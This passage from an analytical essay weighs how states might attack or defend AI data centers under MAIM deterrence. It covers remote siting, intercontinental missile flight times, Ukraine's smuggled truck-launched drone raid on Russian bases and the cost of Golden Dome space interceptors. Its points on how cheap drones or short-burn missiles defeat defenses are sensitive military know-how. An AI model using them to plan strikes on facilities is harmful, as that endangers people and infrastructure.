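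Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Cheap energy is already drawing data centers to remote places. A June 2026 Modern War Institute article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the U.S. Naval War College reports that 67 percent of planned U.S. facilities are in rural areas.

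### American and Chinese territory

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the world regarded missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale." Three countries have since struck data centers, so the taboo is weaker in wartime. WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal," 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the idea of bombing Chinese data centers to prevent a breakthrough there. Stokes acknowledged that this would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

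Distance gives data centers in the United States and China some protection from each other's cheap drones. Iran's drones only had to cross the Gulf, but mainland China is about 7,000 km from the contiguous United States, several times the range of a Shahed. Vogt and Kollars think sites inside either country have some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." The Council on Foreign Relations concluded from the strikes on Yandex that AI's physical infrastructure is vulnerable worldwide, which goes too far for these two countries, at least for cheap drones.

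China is more exposed than the United States, however. The United States has bases, ships and aircraft within reach of China's coast, while China has nothing comparable near America's. To hit an American data center from its own territory, China would need intercontinental missiles. Wright, a physicist at MIT, puts the flight time of a 10,000 km missile at about 35 minutes. Its warhead arrives at around 7 km a second, much faster than the missiles Patriots stopped in the Gulf, so the Emirati package would be of little use. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for such attacks, enough to engage 11 missiles if crews fired four at each.

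Delaney notes that China doesn't seem able to launch its long-range missiles in a way the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. An American president would have half an hour to decide whether one missile heading for Texas was a conventional strike on a data center or the beginning of a nuclear war. That makes the strike very dangerous for China to order, even against an undefended site. A national defense that could reliably stop a few missiles might reduce that danger, because the president could wait before responding.

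Writing for RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But Vogt and Kollars describe enormous new campuses, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and warn that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen of them. A few dozen targets are still a lot for a conventional attack, but concentrating chips at so few sites makes the threat more credible than if there were hundreds. It also lowers the cost of defending each chip.

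### Drones launched from inside a country

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. One base was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while U.S. officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

Distance did not protect the bases, and their air defenses were set up for threats from much farther away. A long-range Shahed takes hours to arrive, but a small drone that takes off 5 km from a site and flies at 100 km/h takes three minutes. In the United States, a data center's guards don't have the authority to shoot it down or jam it, so they would have three minutes to find a police or federal team that does.

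This matters for MAIM because it restores the option of a limited attack, which missile defenses take away. An attack with a few small drones is cheap and deniable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Delaney ranks unattributed sabotage just above cyberattacks and well below missile strikes on his list of what China might do. But a covert attack sends a less precise message, because a government that doesn't know who struck it also doesn't know what it has to stop doing.

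The air bases were easier targets than a data center would be. Bombers parked in the open carry fuel and sometimes weapons, so a small charge can destroy one, and Russia can't build replacements for its older types. A data hall has walls and a roof, and an owner that keeps spares can replace a damaged cooling unit. Ukraine also needed about a year and a half to prepare, and the surprise would be hard to repeat. The owner's best protections are screens around outdoor equipment, spare parts, and a local counter-drone team with legal authority to act. These are much cheaper than Patriots and less likely to alarm a rival government.

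### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the missile defense program now called Golden Dome, meant to protect the whole United States. That May he put its cost at $175 billion. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a constellation of space-based interceptors able to stop one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would by itself cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years.

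Interceptors in orbit would hit missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning. Once the engines stop, a missile can release decoys, which an interceptor can't easily tell from warheads in space. The interceptors would have little time to act. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) says that American and Russian solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and that experts believe China's do too.

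A space-based interceptor can't hover over a launch site, so the system needs many of them. Wright (2018), in *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, calculates that keeping one or two within reach of a launch site at all times takes 300 to 400 satellites, with 40 to 50 in each of seven or eight orbits. In the time available, an interceptor can reach targets up to about 800 km away, so it covers a circle 1,600 km across, and at 7.6 km a second it passes any one launch site in three and a half minutes. The 300 to 400 satellites cover only a narrow band of latitudes. If 20 missiles are launched together from one area, the defender needs 3,000 to 8,000 satellites to get a single shot at each. Each additional missile therefore requires hundreds more satellites, so such a defense is unlikely to pass Nitze's test.

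Companies hope that modern satellites will be much cheaper. Booz Allen Hamilton, a U.S. contractor, proposed 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each for $25 billion. Wright estimates that the part that hits the missile would weigh about 30 kg without its fuel and tanks, and the satellite also has to carry a rocket powerful enough to send that part out of orbit in time. He concludes that satellites this light can't do what the company promised. He also notes that an attacker could build missiles that burn out in under a minute, or use short-range missiles to shoot a hole in the constellation beforehand. Heavier satellites would solve the weight problem, but both tactics would still work against them.

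The space-based layer would also not stop drones launched from trucks or cruise missiles fired from a submarine, and radars that can detect low-flying weapons would cost many billions more. At best the layer would stop a few long-range missiles, so China would have to choose between a very large attack and none. China might not see the layer as purely defensive. Hendrycks and Khoja list advanced missile defense among the weapons that a country with superintelligence might develop quickly, perhaps ending its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Chinese planners who expect AI to make Golden Dome work therefore have a reason to worry about American data centers long before any interceptors are in orbit.
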